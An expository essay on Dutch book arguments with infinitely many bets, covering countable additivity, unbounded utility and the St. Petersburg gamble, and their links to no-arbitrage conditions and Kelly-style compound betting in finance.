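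The difficulty is real. If an agent buys a ticket on some event, sells it, buys it again and so on without end, neither the total price nor the total payoff settles down. Even when the totals do settle, they may depend on the order of the bets. Take an agent that gives the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on the probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which are countably additive. For each odd number n, it buys enough tickets on n to cost 1/n dollars. For each even n, it sells enough to bring in 1/n dollars. In numerical order, the whole collection costs

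1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … ≈ 69 cents.

If the agent instead takes one odd number and then two even ones, in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12 and so on, the same collection costs

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + … ≈ 35 cents.

A bettor can sell the agent the collection in the first order and buy it back in the second, alternating between the two lists. The tickets on each number cancel, and the agent loses about 35 cents whichever number comes up. Stern and Kadane prove that if every convergent series of bets is allowed, this trick works against any countably additive agent that has priced a full range of events, unless the outcomes fall into finitely many events, none of which can be split into two parts that the agent gives positive probability.

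They also prove that the trouble disappears under a condition Adams had used, which allows a series of bets only if, in every outcome, the sizes of its gains and losses have a finite total. The order of the bets then makes no difference, and an agent that has priced every finite combination of its events is safe from a fixed sure loss exactly when its probability is countably additive. De Finetti could still object that this is an added condition, but it is a natural one for anyone keeping accounts, and it does not mention probability.

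De Finetti's other reason was that countable additivity should not be made true by definition. Fréchet wanted to define it into probability, as the theory of length and area does for its measures, and to leave some events without a probability. De Finetti replied that probability already has a meaning, so a convention cannot settle whether infinitely many events of probability zero can add up to a certainty. He required a proof, and coherence supplied one only for finite additivity.

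De Finetti also thought that countable additivity forbids reasonable opinions. Given infinitely many exclusive events, it requires some finite group of them to have nearly all of the total probability. If the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the first ten events have 99.9% of the total. According to Howson (2024, *Beyond finite additivity*), de Finetti objected that the axiom wrongly forbids a uniform distribution over an infinite lottery. *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence* attributes this objection to his views on how much a genuine consistency requirement may demand.

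One of de Finetti's examples shows how far such opinions can be from anything a bettor could test. In it, a coin is tossed normally up to some toss N, and every later toss lands tails. An agent thinks that N is equally likely to be any whole number. For any given number, the agent is then certain that N is greater, so it prices every bet on finitely many tosses as it would for an ordinary coin. Yet it is certain that the long-run proportion of heads is zero.

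### A book that beats countably additive beliefs

If losing to an infinite book made an agent irrational, countable additivity ought at least to prevent such losses. In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee showed that it does not. The agent in McGee's example believes, correctly, that a coin is fair, and someone is going to toss it until it lands tails. Lopez-Wild lists the bets, whose payoffs to the agent, in pounds, begin as follows:

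| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Never tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 | 0 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 0 | +1 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 | +1 |
| All the bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

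(Bet 5 also wins £192 if the first tails comes on toss 5.)

Bet 2, for example, has an expected gain of −4 × ½ + 12 × ¼ = £1. If the first toss is tails, the agent wins £3 on the first bet and loses £4 on the second. If the first tails comes on the second toss, it loses £1 on the first bet, wins £12 on the second and loses £12 on the third. If the first tails comes on the third toss, it loses £1 on the first bet, wins £32 on the third and loses £32 on the fourth. An agent that takes all the bets is certain to lose £1 overall, even though each bet has an expected gain of £1.

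Together, the first n bets amount to paying £1 for a lottery ticket with one chance in 2ⁿ of winning (n + 1) × 2ⁿ pounds. After ten bets, the agent has one chance in 1,024 of winning £11,264, which it values at £11. The next bet replaces this ticket with one that is half as likely to win but has a prize more than twice as large. Each exchange raises the ticket's value to the agent by £1, but if the agent keeps exchanging forever, it never collects a prize.

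McGee's Dutch book also works only if the bettor has unlimited funds. If the agent can collect no more than £1,000, the bettor can offer only six of these bets, because a seventh might leave the bettor owing £1,023. The agent then expects to gain £6. As with the doubling strategy, an agent who bets at fair prices can't be exploited as long as the bettor's credit is limited.

In a 2020 book on Dutch book arguments, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded that McGee's example defeats the argument for countable additivity. If countably additive beliefs can also lose to a book of infinitely many bets, losing to one does not show that beliefs are irrational.

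### Binding oneself in advance

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, go further and conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. In their view, the best reason to worry about a Dutch book is that it exposes a conflict in the agent's judgements. An agent who finds each bet favourable is committed to finding the whole package favourable, yet can work out that the package loses. They accept that this commitment holds for finite packages but deny that it extends to infinite ones.

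Their main example involves no probabilities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. She wants to eat as much as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and she will be expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever else she takes, adding any given piece makes her better off, since one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. But if she takes them all, she is expelled. This could not happen if she had only finitely many combinations of pieces to choose from, because one would be best, and it would include every piece that always helps.

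If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should take some large finite number of them. No number is best, because she could always take one more, but many choices are much better than taking everything. Arntzenius and colleagues give the same advice to someone offered a version of McGee's bets, where taking a finite number is better than taking none, which is better than taking all of them.

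If Eve decides about one piece at a time, the result depends on whether she can commit herself. She could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and then stop. If she only intends to stop, she will have a good reason to take another after the millionth piece. Arntzenius and colleagues say that when she is sure her present choice has no influence on later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Agents like this suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". The commitment has to be extremely reliable, because even an independent chance of one in ten million of weakening at each later piece would make her certain to take infinitely many.

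This weakens the inference from unexploitability to countable additivity, even for the machine Omohundro imagines, which could find and repair all its weaknesses. The machine could change its beliefs, but it could also keep them and commit to stopping after some number of bets. An observer who saw that nobody could take its money would not know which it had done.

The apple may not be representative of all infinite packages, however. Eve's penalty applies only to infinite collections of pieces, so it cannot be predicted from any finite number of them. In another of their examples, the archangel Gabriel believes that God is equally likely to choose any of infinitely many planets, and Satan offers him a bet on each one. The bet on planet n costs Gabriel $2 if God chooses that planet and otherwise pays him $1/2^n, which is 50 cents for planet 1, 25 cents for planet 2, and so on. Gabriel considers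 himself almost certain to win each bet. But if he takes them all, his winnings total less than $1 and he loses $2 on the chosen planet, so he ends up more than $1 behind whichever planet God chooses.

Here Gabriel's valuation changes suddenly when the number of bets becomes infinite, but the result does not. Once Satan has offered the bet on the chosen planet, Gabriel is behind, and the later bets pay too little to change that. Yet the first n bets look better and better to Gabriel as n grows, even though the package they approach is a certain loss. The same is true of McGee's agent, so we need some other reason to treat the two books differently.

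### Which infinite books to count

In lecture notes from 2003, which Lopez-Wild describes, the statistician David Freedman allows an infinite series of bets only if two conditions hold. First, the running total of the agent's gains and losses must converge in every outcome as the agent takes more bets. Second, there must be a single number L such that the running total stays within L dollars of zero, whatever the outcome and however many bets the agent has taken.

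Under this rule, an agent is open to a Dutch book unless its beliefs are countably additive. The rule allows the countable book against an agent whose beliefs are only finitely additive, because the running total stays between −$1 and $1. It also allows Gabriel's bets, whose totals stay between −$2 and $1. It excludes McGee's book, because the possible prizes grow without limit, and the trick with the order of the bets, because it requires ever more tickets on ever less likely numbers.

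To see that countably additive agents are safe, let Xₙ be the agent's total gain from the first n bets and X its gain from them all. Each Xₙ has an expected value of zero at the agent's own prices. By the dominated convergence theorem, if Xₙ converges to X in every outcome and never exceeds a fixed size, then

E(Xₙ) → E(X)

under any countably additive probability. So E(X) is zero as well. A certain loss would have a negative expected value, so X cannot be one. The theorem fails for merely finitely additive probabilities. A ticket that pays a dollar if the number is at most n approaches a certain dollar as n grows, but an agent with uniform beliefs always values it at nothing.

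Lopez-Wild proposes a more general rule that allows every series of bets that converges in mean. This rule excludes McGee's book. The proposed theorem is that the allowed bets can guarantee an agent a loss exactly when its beliefs are not countably additive. This would answer Pettigrew, since it is reasonable to blame an agent for losses that other beliefs would have avoided.

The theorem does not hold as Lopez-Wild states it. The paper defines convergence in mean as E(Xₙ) → E(X), but the standard definition is the stronger condition

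E|Xₙ − X| → 0.

A bet that wins or loses n dollars on a fair coin has an expected value of zero for every n, but its payoff does not approach zero as n grows. Convergence in mean also does not limit payoffs, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, suppose that for each n, a ticket pays n dollars if a fair coin first lands tails on toss n. Together these tickets cost $2 and their total payoff converges in mean, but that payoff can be any whole number of dollars.

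Under the standard definition, the countable Dutch book itself fails the test if we judge convergence by the agent's own beliefs. An agent that gives away a ticket on every whole number has, after n tickets, lost a dollar if the number is at most n and nothing otherwise, whereas the whole book loses a dollar for certain. The two losses differ by a dollar whenever the number is above n, and for every n the agent is certain that it is. So E|Xₙ − X| is 1 for every n instead of approaching zero.

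The problem is general. If every Xₙ has an expected value of zero and E|Xₙ − X| tends to zero, then X also has an expected value of zero, even under a merely finitely additive probability. An agent that valued a package at zero could therefore not be certain of losing at least some fixed amount on it. It might still lose a varying amount in every outcome, like the agent that gives away the asset paying 1/n. But some merely finitely additive agents cannot be made to lose in every outcome at all. In the example of the share that must eventually jump, the prices gave each possible day of the jump a positive probability, and these probabilities added up to one half. A package that lost money whichever day the jump came would have a negative expected value at those prices, so no series of bets that converges in mean could produce such a package.

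We could judge convergence by a probability other than the agent's, but then the wrong books might count as convergent. Suppose an onlooker thinks McGee's coin has a 1/4 chance of landing heads. The onlooker's probability that the first tails comes on toss n is then 3/4ⁿ. The first n bets differ from the whole book only in that case, by (n + 1) × 2ⁿ pounds, so the average difference is 3(n + 1)/2ⁿ pounds, which tends to zero. McGee's book therefore converges in mean for the onlooker, though not for the agent. Freedman's rule avoids the problem because the limit L does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

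Lopez-Wild also claims that any agent is open to a Dutch book if we allow every series of bets that converges in each outcome. This holds only if there are infinitely many possible events. If the agent bets only on a single coin toss, a convergent series of fair bets adds up to another fair bet. Stern and Kadane's result about indivisible events gives the exact conditions under which a countably additive agent is an exception to the claim.

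### The same limits in finance

Freedman's limits are also weak-star limits, the kind Kreps used to define a free lunch. A weak-star limit must be approximated to within any given tolerance in expected value, under any finite set of countably additive probabilities at once. If Xₙ stays within fixed bounds and converges to X in every outcome, then by dominated convergence its expected value under each of these probabilities converges to that of X. Because the set is finite, the expected values are all within the tolerance from some n onwards.

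The money that a merely finitely additive agent loses to Freedman's books is therefore a free lunch for the bettor. McGee's book is not a free lunch, because the panel can include a judge who thinks the coin is fair and expects the bettor to lose n pounds on the first n bets. Kreps's definition covers more than Freedman's. It allows limits that no single sequence of trades approaches, it lets the bettor throw money away, and its reference probability also rules out prices that disagree about which events are impossible. But for an agent that has priced every event, both lead to countable additivity for much the same reason.

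Whether an agent should care about such limits depends partly on who is betting against it. Nobody can collect on infinitely many tickets, but a well-informed bettor may not need to. Suppose the agent gives away tickets on whole numbers, and the winning number comes from a process with countably additive chances. Some finite batch of tickets then has at least a 99.9% chance of including the winner. If the chances are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, ten tickets are enough. If the chances are spread evenly over a trillion numbers, a bettor with a million tickets will almost certainly win nothing. So the agent's beliefs are likely to lose it money in practice only if the bettor knows roughly where the number will fall, or can take enough tickets to win without knowing.

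### A sure loss in two trades

An agent with uniform beliefs about the whole numbers can also lose money for certain in just two trades, if it learns something in between. The agent gives the odd numbers a probability of ½. Now divide the whole numbers into the groups

{1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12}, …

Each group has one odd number and two even ones. If the agent learns only which group contains the winning number, it will treat the three members as equally likely and give "odd" a probability of ⅓. This holds for every group, so the agent already knows that its probability for "odd" will fall from ½ to ⅓.

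Philosophers call such beliefs non-conglomerable. Beliefs are conglomerable if the agent's probability for an event always lies within the range of probabilities it would have after learning which member of a partition is true. In this example, that range contains only ⅓. A bettor who knows nothing about the lottery can sell the agent a ticket on "odd" for 50 cents, wait for someone to announce the group, and buy the ticket back for 33 cents, so the agent loses 17 cents.

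The usual formula for conditional probability gives no answer here because it divides the probability of "odd and in this group" by the probability of the group, and both are zero. Arntzenius and colleagues give every number the same infinitely small probability, which makes the ratio ⅓. One could also take conditional beliefs as basic and rely on the symmetry between the three numbers.

De Finetti's objection to infinite books does not apply easily to this case. The bettor's plan can be described as infinitely many conditional bets, one for each group that might be announced, but only one of them ever takes effect, so there is no infinite sum of gains to interpret. A defender of uniform beliefs has to argue instead that the agent should not update in this way, or should not trade on the result.

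Arntzenius and colleagues choose the latter and recommend that an agent in this position commit beforehand to refusing the second trade. They admit that such beliefs have strange consequences. Gabriel can acquire almost any degree of belief by asking a suitable question. If he divides the planets into groups of five, with one odd-numbered planet in each, and asks which group contains God's choice, the answer will lower his probability that God chose an odd-numbered planet to ⅕. If each group had four odd-numbered planets, the answer would raise it to ⅘. An exploiter who picked the question could therefore set the agent's next price.

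Countable additivity prevents this when the members of the partition can be listed one after another, because the agent's present probability must then be a weighted average of its possible later ones. But some partitions have too many members to list. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, a dart lands at random on a square board. An agent with ordinary, countably additive beliefs gives a probability of ⅓ to R, the left third of the board. R contains as many vertical lines as there are points in the rest of the board, so we can pair the lines in R one-to-one with those points. Someone then tells the agent only that the dart landed either on a certain line or on the point paired with it.

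An agent that thinks the dart could have landed anywhere will presumably consider the line much more likely than the single point. If it gives the line a probability of at least ⅔ in every such case, its probability for R will certainly rise from ⅓ to ⅔ or more. A bettor can buy a ticket on R from the agent for 33 cents before the announcement and sell it back for 67 cents afterwards. Freedman's rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent has made only two small bets.

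The agent could avoid the certain loss by having no beliefs conditional on events of probability zero. Arntzenius and colleagues think this gives up too much. Learning exactly which vertical line the dart hit is also learning something that had probability zero, and they do not think an agent's response to such news can be entirely unconstrained. If every certain loss of this kind showed irrationality, countable additivity would not be enough to make an agent rational. A defender of the argument would also have to specify how the agent may respond to an event it had given probability zero, or restrict what an exploiter may tell it between trades.

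## Unbounded utility and the choice of unit

Countable additivity constrains what an agent will pay for tickets on events, whose payoffs are always bounded. It does not determine what the agent will pay for a bet whose payoff has no upper limit. An agent with countably additive beliefs can price such a bet as though some probability lay beyond every whole number.

### Paying $4 for a $2 bet

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and a token pays a dollar for every toss. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the token's expected payoff in dollars is

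1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the three-state currency example, use this payoff to show how little coherence requires. Any price from $2 upwards is coherent. A lower price is incoherent because the token never pays less than a version capped at, say, 50 tosses. The capped version has finitely many possible payoffs, so the agent must price it at its expected value, which is within a trillionth of a cent of $2. To profit from a price above $2, a bettor would have to sell the agent the token and offset the possible payout with other bets. But any finite combination of tickets has a largest payoff, so the agent comes out ahead if the run of tails is long enough. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2013) extends coherence to unbounded payoffs generally and allows infinite prices.

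Suppose the agent pays $4 for the token. For each n, there is a ticket that pays n dollars if the first head comes on toss n. Together the tickets cost $2 and pay exactly what the token pays. The other $2 of the token's price is not attached to any outcome, even though the agent's probabilities for the outcomes add up to 1. This extra $2 also depends on the seller having unlimited credit. If the seller could never pay more than $1,000, the token's payout would be capped and the agent would have to price it at almost exactly $2.

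An agent that pays $4 must also price some bets differently even though they offer the same chances. Let X be the number of tosses, and toss one more coin. If it lands heads, let W₁ = X + 1 and W₂ = 1. If it lands tails, swap them. W₁ is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and so on, just like X, and so is W₂. But in every outcome

W₁ + W₂ − X = 2.

If all three payoffs had the same price v, then v + v − v = 2, so v would be 2. An agent that pays $4 for X must price W₁ and W₂ at $6 together, for instance at $3 each. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem cannot describe this agent, because it starts from preferences between probability distributions, and all three payoffs have the same distribution.

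A bettor can take the agent's money in two trades with the help of a referee, who watches the tosses and also tosses a second coin until it has landed heads twice. If X is at least 2, the referee announces X. If X is 1, the referee announces one more than the number of times the second coin was tossed. After hearing "2", the agent knows that the token pays $2. After "3", it pays $3 or $1 with equal probability. After "4", it pays $4 with probability ⅓ and $1 with probability ⅔. In general, after hearing k, the agent gives k dollars a probability of 1/(k − 1) and one dollar the rest, which makes the token worth

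(k + (k − 2))/(k − 1) = 2 dollars.

So the bettor sells the token for $4 and buys it back for $2 after the announcement, whatever it is. The same strategy works at any price above $2. As with the uniform lottery, de Finetti's condition does not rule out this Dutch book, because the agent's prices after the news amount to infinitely many conditional bets. Unlike the uniform lottery, which needed merely finitely additive beliefs, this example uses countably additive probabilities, and the problem comes from the price alone.

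### Keeping accounts in tokens

Suppose the agent that values a token at $4 keeps its accounts in tokens. A ticket that pays one token if the first head comes on toss n is worth n/2ⁿ dollars to it. Dividing by four gives a price of n/2ⁿ⁺² tokens. The table also shows the prices if the agent valued a token at $2.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum over all n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dollar ticket, in dollars | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 1 |
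| One-token ticket, in tokens, if a token is worth $4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.063 | ½ |
| One-token ticket, in tokens, if a token is worth $2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 1 |

A certain token costs one token, so half of the probability is missing from the middle row. An observer who saw only those prices would conclude that the agent's beliefs were finitely but not countably additive, and that it gave a probability of at least one half to the first head coming after toss 20, or after any other given toss. An observer who saw the dollar prices for the same agent and the same trades would put the chance of the first head coming after toss 20 at about one in a million. In the three-state example, a change of currency altered the probabilities that an observer would infer, and here it also alters whether those probabilities are countably additive.

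The unit can also decide what counts as exploitation. Suppose the agent sells a one-token ticket on every possible toss. It collects half a token in total and must pay out one token, so it is certain to lose half a token. Freedman's rule allows an infinite series of bets only if the running total stays within a fixed limit. The agent is never more than one token up or down, but its total has no limit in dollars because a token can be worth any whole number of dollars. The same bets therefore count as exploitation when measured in tokens but not when measured in dollars.

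Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, trace a similar ambiguity in Savage's theory to the choice of which acts to treat as having a constant value. They prove that one can recover a unique utility, which may vary with the state, without assuming that any prize has a constant value. The method requires knowing the agent's preferences over hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of nature. A bettor cannot offer such acts, since the state of nature is what they are betting on. So we could not tell from even a complete record of an agent's bets whether its beliefs are countably additive, unless we already knew which unit it values equally in every state.

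### A ticket with no fair price

The agent with the token could avoid exploitation by lowering its price to $2. The same remedy isn't available for the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 if the first head comes on toss 1, $4 if on toss 2, $8 if on toss 3, and so on. Each possible toss adds a dollar to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally. To her, the gamble is worth more than n dollars for every n, because it beats a version that stops paying after n tosses. But anything better than every finite sum, such as an infinite amount of money, would be worth more to her than the gamble, because the gamble always pays a finite sum. So no certain outcome, real or invented, could be worth exactly as much to Lin as the gamble.

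This is a problem for attempts to give the gamble an infinite number as its value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) sets out one such theory using hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes. An advantage of the theory is that a half chance of the gamble is worth half as much as the gamble. But if some outcome had the gamble's hyperreal value for certain, Lin would prefer it to the gamble, because it would be better than any result the gamble could have.

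The extra-coin trick also works here. Let S be the gamble's payoff. If the extra coin lands heads, one ticket pays 2S and another pays $2. If it lands tails, the payoffs swap. Each ticket has the same chance of each payoff as the original gamble, but together the tickets always pay $2 more than two copies of S. But if values add up and depend only on the chances, the two packages must have the same value. Russell and Isaacs mention a 2009 theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane about this kind of conflict.

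Lin's preferences also cost her money. She has a St. Petersburg ticket, A. Someone across town offers her $100 and another ticket, B, played with a different coin, in exchange for A. The ride costs $50, which would leave her with B plus $50. That seems better to her than A, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. She would rather keep A than have $116, so she goes home with A and $50 less. She would have refused the swap whatever B had paid.

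Lin can lose money even if she foresees the trade. In a variation, the other person will come to Lin, tell her what A has paid, and offer to swap it for B if she pays $100. She knows she would accept after hearing any result, but she now thinks the trade would be bad. So she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, when she could have met the person, kept A and saved the $50.

Lin makes only two choices, and nobody has to add up infinitely many bets. Only the number of possible answers to a question is infinite, which Russell and Isaacs consider entirely normal, since nobody has a finite list of what they might see out of a window. They trace her losses to a violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of events, each with positive probability, and B is at least as good as A given each event, then B must be at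 least as good overall. If B is also better given at least one event, it must be better overall. The pricing of the $4 token violates the principle too, because the token is worth $2 after every announcement.

If restricted to finite lists, this principle is essentially Savage's Sure Thing Principle, the counterpart of the independence axiom that Yudkowsky defends with the Allais switch. The case for the finite principle is that violating it leads people to pick dominated plans and pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that almost the same case supports the countable principle.

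### What the countable principle allows

The countable principle does not require a bounded utility function. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, for whom the gain from going to the aquarium instead of staying home is infinitely larger than the gain from going to the park. She always picks the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. No real-valued utility function represents these preferences, but they satisfy the principle.

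The countable form of independence excludes an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last. Prospect A is at least twice as good as prospect B, relative to staying home, if a coin flip between A and staying home is at least as good as B for certain. Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the countable form of independence exactly when we can represent them by possibly infinite lists of utilities between −1 and 1, compared entry by entry as in a dictionary.

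Getting from these lists to a single bounded number also requires continuity, which Maggie violates. Bales could find no guaranteed loss for agents who violate this axiom. Even if an argument from exploitation establishes these lists, it does not establish the usual conclusion that the agent has a real-valued utility function.

### The exchange over McGee's bets

Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* (2008) discusses McGee's Dutch book, which a reader had cited as proof that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, Yudkowsky blames such paradoxes on infinities not constructed as limits of finite cases. The payoff from taking all of McGee's bets is not the limit of the payoffs from taking finitely many, so Yudkowsky sees no reason why the right decision about the infinite set should be the limit of the right finite decisions. Like Arntzenius and colleagues,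 Yudkowsky would take some enormous number of bets and stop.

Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent Yudkowsky the paper, replied that if utility is bounded, the expected value of all the bets together is the sum of their separate expected values, so choosing each bet by its expected value always gives the right result. He accused Yudkowsky of defending Bayesian decision theory while accepting Dutch books and declining to choose by expected utility. Yudkowsky answered that a bound would implement "the wrong morality", because at some point the agent would prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of unimaginably more.

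Yudkowsky also argued that bounding utility would not remove the problem. An agent whose utility can never exceed $1 might swap 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then swap that for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on forever without collecting anything. Discounting future rewards prevents this. If each day's delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by 10%, it accepts the first two swaps and refuses the third. But discounting is a further assumption about what the agent wants, and adding it for this reason means choosing the agent's values to avoid exploitation.

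Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for McGee's bets. As Russell and Isaacs point out, every plan for those bets is dominated by some other plan, so picking a dominated one is hardly a fault. The reply does not help Lin, because Lin could have stayed at home, and no available plan dominates staying at home.

Jaynes's objection has some force against her case. Suppose both tickets become worthless if the coin has not landed heads within 1,000 tosses. A is then worth $1,000 to her, and she makes the swap only if B has paid at least $1,024. This happens about once in 512 trips, and by her own valuation the large prizes on those trips justify the journey. She is certain to lose only when the number of tosses is unlimited, though with the limit she still comes home $50 poorer almost every time.

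### Bound the utility, restrict the bets or accept the loss

According to *Evaluating the Infinite*, many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utility is irrational. A bound does prevent exploitation. If Lin stopped caring about money above $1,024, the St. Petersburg ticket would be worth $11 to her, and she would complete the swap whatever B had paid. The token would also have to be priced at its expected utility. But the need to avoid exploitation doesn't determine what the bound should be. A bound of 2¹⁰⁰ dollars would make the ticket worth $101 and would also protect Lin from exploitation.

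In the 1999 paper that presents the bets, McGee also objects that any ceiling on utility would make an agent willing to give up a thousand years of happiness, if they start late enough, for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would prefer any positive chance of extra years of life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, provided the number of years is large enough for that chance. Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences reasonable, even though those preferences lead to the same trouble as Lin's, and admit that they are not sure what to think. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* adopts a bounded utility function because of several intuitions, but gives no argument for it that its author finds fully satisfying.

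Restricting the bets keeps Lin's attitude to money but admits only gambles with a finite expected value, each priced at that value. If every bettor has limited funds, all gambles already have finite expected values. Otherwise the restriction has to apply to the agent's beliefs as well as to the offers it considers. If Lin thinks there is one chance in a billion that someone will give her a St. Petersburg ticket tomorrow, her expected wealth is already infinite. To keep it finite, she must either rule such windfalls out completely or give larger ones probabilities that shrink fast enough. An agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could generate cannot do this for an unbounded, computable utility function, because some of those hypotheses describe St. Petersburg gambles. The restriction therefore conflicts with the open-mindedness that would have protected the agent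 with the biased coin.

One can also keep unbounded utility and accept that an agent may lose money in such cases. Arntzenius and colleagues do so for some two-round games, again blaming the loss on the agent's inability to bind itself. Russell and Isaacs reply that this excuse does not depend on infinity. It would equally excuse the agent that pays twice to move the Allais switch, and the money-pump argument for independence would then fail even with finitely many outcomes. Lin could avoid the loss by committing to the swap before she hears about B. Russell and Isaacs call this giving up, because decision theory would then guide only the choice of a plan, not the later choices. Committing would still stop anyone from taking her money, and an agent with the Allais preferences could protect itself in the same way.

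## Unlimited profit from a limited stake as the test of exploitation

Another way to deal with cases like Lin's is to tolerate some sure losses and call an agent exploitable only if a bettor with a limited stake can win an unlimited amount from it. Finance theorists use this standard to study markets where arbitrages exist but investors can still plan sensibly. Two theories of forecasting, one from the AI safety literature, use similar standards without a reference probability.

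### What a dollar can become

Suppose a bettor starts with some money and may make any series of trades that never puts them in debt. In *Finitely Additive Probabilities and the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Kardaras (2009) defines an arbitrage of the first kind as a payoff that is never negative, may be positive, and can be obtained from any positive starting sum, however small. The condition NA1 is that no such payoff exists. An agent that gives away the asset paying 1/n dollars violates NA1, because a bettor can take a billion units without risking any money.

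NA1 is equivalent to a limit on what a single dollar can become. Let W stand for the final wealth from any permitted strategy that starts with $1. The limit requires that

the largest possible value of P(W > m) → 0 as m → ∞,

where P is the reference probability. In this form, finance calls the condition "no unbounded profit with bounded risk", or NUPBR.

If a bettor can secure the same payoff for 1/n dollars for every n, then one dollar can secure n times that payoff for every n, so there is no limit on W. Conversely, Kardaras shows that if there is no limit on W, there is an event A with positive probability such that, for every n, some strategy turns $1 into more than n dollars whenever A happens. Scaled down by a factor of n, that strategy costs 1/n dollars and pays at least a dollar on A. The bettor can therefore buy a ticket on A at any positive price, which is an arbitrage of the first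 kind.

*The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* (2008) describes an ordinary arbitrage as "the certainty of making something more out of something", and an unlimited profit as the possibility of making a considerable amount out of almost nothing. A market can have either without the other, and no free lunch with vanishing risk (NFLVR) holds exactly when it has neither. Fair odds do not allow unlimited profit. A bettor who starts with $1, bets on a fair coin at even odds and never goes into debt has at most a 1/m chance of ever reaching $m. Doubling the bet after each loss does not help, because the bettor soon runs out of money.

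### Staking a fifth of one's wealth

The agent that offers even odds on a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads does not pass. Suppose a bettor stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth on tails each time, so that wealth is multiplied by 1 + f on tails and 1 − f on heads. The logarithm of wealth then grows on average by

g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

per flip. This is largest at f = 0.2, where it is about 0.020.

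| Fraction staked on tails | Average growth of log wealth per flip | $1 after 1,000 flips with 400 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $3.4 million |
| 20% | 0.020 | $556 million |
| 40% | −0.002 | 9 cents |
| 100% | minus infinity | nothing |

The bettor who stakes a fifth can lose at most the original dollar, and ends with less than that dollar only if there are at least 450 heads, which has a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. If the flips continue forever, this bettor's wealth grows without limit with probability 1.

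The 20% strategy is what finance calls the numéraire portfolio. Any other strategy's wealth, divided by this one's, does not rise on average. *The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* proves that NUPBR holds exactly when such a portfolio exists and its final wealth is finite. For the coin, the bettor's wealth is the reciprocal of the weights that turn the biased coin into a fair one, so the wealth grows without limit as the weights shrink to zero.

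The bettor need not know the bias in advance. Suppose that before each flip, the bettor estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2) and stakes the fraction that would be best if that estimate were right. After 1,000 flips with 400 heads, in any order, this bettor has about $22 million. A bettor who knew the bias would have 26 times as much, but the agent still loses heavily. The bettor must look for the right kind of pattern, and one who looked only for a constant bias could miss a coin that favoured heads and tails on alternate flips.

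Compound betting also explains how fast an agent's errors must shrink. In Schachermayer's series of bets with edges αₙ, a free lunch existed unless the sum of the αₙ² was finite. The best compound bettor's log wealth grows on average by −½ log(1 − αₙ²) on the nth bet, which is about αₙ²/2 when αₙ is small. If the edges are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, all the bets together add only ½ log 2 to log wealth, which typically turns $1 into $1.41. With edges of 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/√4 and so on, $1 typically becomes about $1,000 after a million bets and keeps growing.

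### An arbitrage that an investor should ignore

The standard example of a market with an arbitrage but no unlimited profit uses a process called the three-dimensional Bessel process. A point starts at distance 1 from the origin and moves through space by Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The price S of a share is the point's distance from the origin, and it follows the equation

dS = (1/S) dt + dB,

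where B is one-dimensional Brownian motion. The term 1/S pushes the price upwards, most strongly when it is low, and the price never reaches zero. People can trade the share for one unit of time, with no interest on cash.

Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the share avoids zero for the whole period. Without the upward push, the share would have a 68% chance of avoiding zero, so the ticket would be worth 68 cents. As in Black-Scholes-Merton option pricing, a trader can reproduce the ticket by buying and selling the share, and the cost does not depend on the push. The ticket therefore costs 68 cents in this market too, even though it is certain to pay, so a trader can turn $1 into $1.46 without risk. *The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* gives a simpler strategy that turns $1 into $1.19.

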